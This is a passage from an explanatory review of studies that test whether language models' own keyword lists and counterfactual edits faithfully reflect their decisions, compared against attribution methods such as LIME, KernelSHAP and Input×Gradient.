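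Some of the published numbers look like copying errors. For Llama, the comparison methods have the same scores for fields as for words on all ten datasets, and their scores for ChatGPT-5 on words are identical to those for Claude on fields. The conclusion still holds without these numbers. For ChatGPT-5 on fields, the self-explanations averaged 0.15 to 0.24, Lemon 0.08 and CERTA 0.03. For Claude on words, the self-explanations averaged 0.13 to 0.19, Lemon 0.06 and CERTA 0.03.

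Self-explanations also changed with the prompt. Teofili and colleagues tried a plain request, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one that included ten worked examples. They compared the rankings of fields using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was between 0.61 and 0.66 for ChatGPT-5 but only between 0.31 and 0.37 for Claude. Some of this change could reflect a real difference in how the model reached its decision, because a new prompt in effect creates a new model. Even so, a user who words the request differently may get a different explanation for the same match.

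The drawback of the comparison methods is their cost, which Teofili and colleagues reduced with a hybrid method, Ellmer:

1. Ask the model for its most important fields or words with each of the three prompts.
2. Keep the ones that appear most often.
3. Run CERTA or Lemon on those alone, and add more if their scores account for too little of the total.

For Claude on words, Ellmer with CERTA averaged 0.05, close to the 0.03 of CERTA alone. Ellmer used 10 to 100 times fewer tokens than the full methods. This is some evidence in favor of self-explanations, because a search limited mainly to the words a model named would have done much worse if those words had nothing to do with its decision. The models seem better at naming a few words that include the decisive ones than at ranking them correctly.

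The same study also found that Claude's self-explanations appeared much less faithful for wrong decisions than for right ones, with a difference of 0.47 to 0.48 under two of the prompts. This difference may instead be a sign that the explanations for wrong decisions were faithful, because the measure tracks correct answers. When a model is wrong, removing its real reason may lead it to the right answer, which raises the curve and makes a faithful explanation look unfaithful. A measure that counted changes from the original decision would avoid this.

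### Why the results conflict

Differences in the strength of the comparison method probably explain much of the conflict. On the invented film review, the model's list of *superb* and *dull* matched or beat the words from Input×Gradient on comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap, but matched or did worse than those from KernelSHAP. Whether a researcher concluded that the model explains itself well would therefore depend on which of the two methods they used.

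In the published results, the advantage of computed lists over models' own keywords varies roughly with the comparison methods used. Computed lists had no general advantage in the 2024 study by Randl and colleagues, which relied on simple gradient-based methods. They had a large advantage in the study by Teofili and colleagues, whose comparison methods were designed for the task and tested many altered records. These results do not show that self-explanations have become less faithful over time, because the newer studies changed the tasks and comparison methods as well as the models.

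Coarse outputs also hide differences. Huang and colleagues had only rounded confidence values, which made LIME's scores less precise and the test less sensitive. The results for Granite show a similar effect within one study. On XSUM, the best computed ranking scored 100 percent higher than the model's own when the target was a probability, but only 24 percent higher when the target was a comparison of texts. A tie on a closed model is therefore weaker evidence that its keywords are faithful than a tie on an open model with exact probabilities.

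How much the keywords chosen by a model, a person and an attribution method differ depends on the task. If one word settles the decision, as in many food recalls, all three will tend to find it. In longer texts with redundant evidence, a list can name several sensible words and still miss the combination that matters. In record matching, the evidence lies in differences between two records, such as "D850" in one camera listing and "D750" in the other. People may rarely write down which words decided such a comparison, so imitating human explanations would help a model less there than with film reviews.

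The keyword lists also varied in length, from one or two phrases for food recalls to five words for even the shortest Persian texts. Masking five words can remove most of a short message, so flip rates from these studies are not comparable.

The studies also removed words in different ways. Huang and colleagues deleted them without leaving a gap. They suggest that ChatGPT often treated the result as a typing error and filled in the missing word, which would make every keyword list look less faithful. Randl and colleagues replaced the words with visible masks. These sometimes led to a default answer or a reply that text was missing, which can make every list look more faithful. Both effects can make good and bad lists harder to tell apart.

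### Evidence on the four methods

No study above includes saliency maps or Integrated Gradients, so a comparison of all four methods with model-named keywords has to draw on related methods:

| Method | Closest comparison with a model's own explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | None | Unknown |
| Input×Gradient | Phrases named by models of 2 to 8 billion parameters (Randl and colleagues) | No general advantage for the attributions |
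| Integrated Gradients | None | Unknown |
| KernelSHAP | LIME against ChatGPT's keywords (Huang and colleagues); a SHAP variant against rankings of sentences and phrases (Monteiro Paes and colleagues) | LIME ahead on comprehensiveness and roughly level otherwise; the SHAP variant ahead in all six comparisons |

KernelSHAP has the strongest evidence of the four, but that evidence is indirect because it comes from LIME and a SHAP variant. LIME weights altered texts differently from KernelSHAP, and the SHAP variant limits how many units it removes at once and how far apart they can be. Single-word deletion, which is not one of the four, has the most direct support, because the words it selected clearly outperformed the model's own keywords in the experiment by Doi and colleagues.

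In *Self-AMPLIFY* (2024), Bhan and colleagues added keywords to the worked examples in a small language model's prompt to improve its answers. They used both KernelSHAP keywords and keywords named by the model. They tested how useful the keywords were in the examples, so their results don't show which kind is more faithful.

### Tests that do not delete words

Newer studies often test self-explanations without removing words. One approach is to have a model edit a text so that its own decision changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, did this with ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews by sentiment and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each model then made a small edit to the text and classified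 the edited version.

Larger models changed their own decisions much more often. The correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87, and the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also made more of their edits inside passages that people had marked as evidence, with a correlation of 0.78.

The most relevant result for keywords comes from a version in which the model named the key evidence for its decision before editing it. The edits became smaller and matched human-marked passages better, but they changed the decision less often. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that naming evidence first can make an explanation look better without making it more faithful, because the edits follow the structure of the prompt. Their results do not quite prove this, because a smaller edit is less likely to change a decision even if it targets the right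 words. Comparing edits of equal size would show whether the named evidence was a worse guide.

A capable model can also succeed through its knowledge of language alone, as in the rewriting test by Doi and colleagues. The increase with size may therefore come partly or entirely from larger models being better at editing text, rather than at identifying their own reasons.

Testing how well explanations help predict a model's answers partly answers this objection, because explanations from other models provide a control. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations did better than this control, but the improvements were modest. The explanations raised the share of correct predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

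In this test, larger Qwen 3 models gave more helpful explanations. Gemma 3 models showed a similar trend, but proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 showed no clear one. More reasoning also helped little. Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly and that size matters less once a model passes a modest level of ability. The share of explanations that misled every predicting model was 15.1 percent for the smallest Qwen 3 model and between 5.8 and 8.8 percent for the proprietary models they list.

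When models predicted a person's income, changing the person's education raised the likelihood of a misleading explanation by a factor of about 1.4, while changing sensitive traits (sex, race or age) made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues infer that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features that matter most to the task. A keyword list may avoid part of this difficulty, because it only has to name education, not describe how the model weighed it. But omitting that description could make the list less useful for predicting the model's next decision. Mayne and colleagues tested only explanations in sentences, so how much keywords would help is unknown.

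In a July 2026 opinion paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that standard faithfulness tests are poorly suited to self-explanations in general, which they describe as "highly plausible, questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable". For example, an explanation can be useful if it leads a person to notice an error in the answer, whether or not it describes how the model produced that answer.

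This argument is stronger for explanations in sentences than for keywords. A sentence such as "the reviewer admires the director's ambition" does not identify any words to delete, and there may be no simple experiment that could disprove it. A list that gives *superb* and *dull* as the reasons for a decision is a narrower claim, and running the model without those words tests it directly. Usefulness also needs its own test, because a person who trusts a plausible but wrong list may overlook the error it should have revealed.
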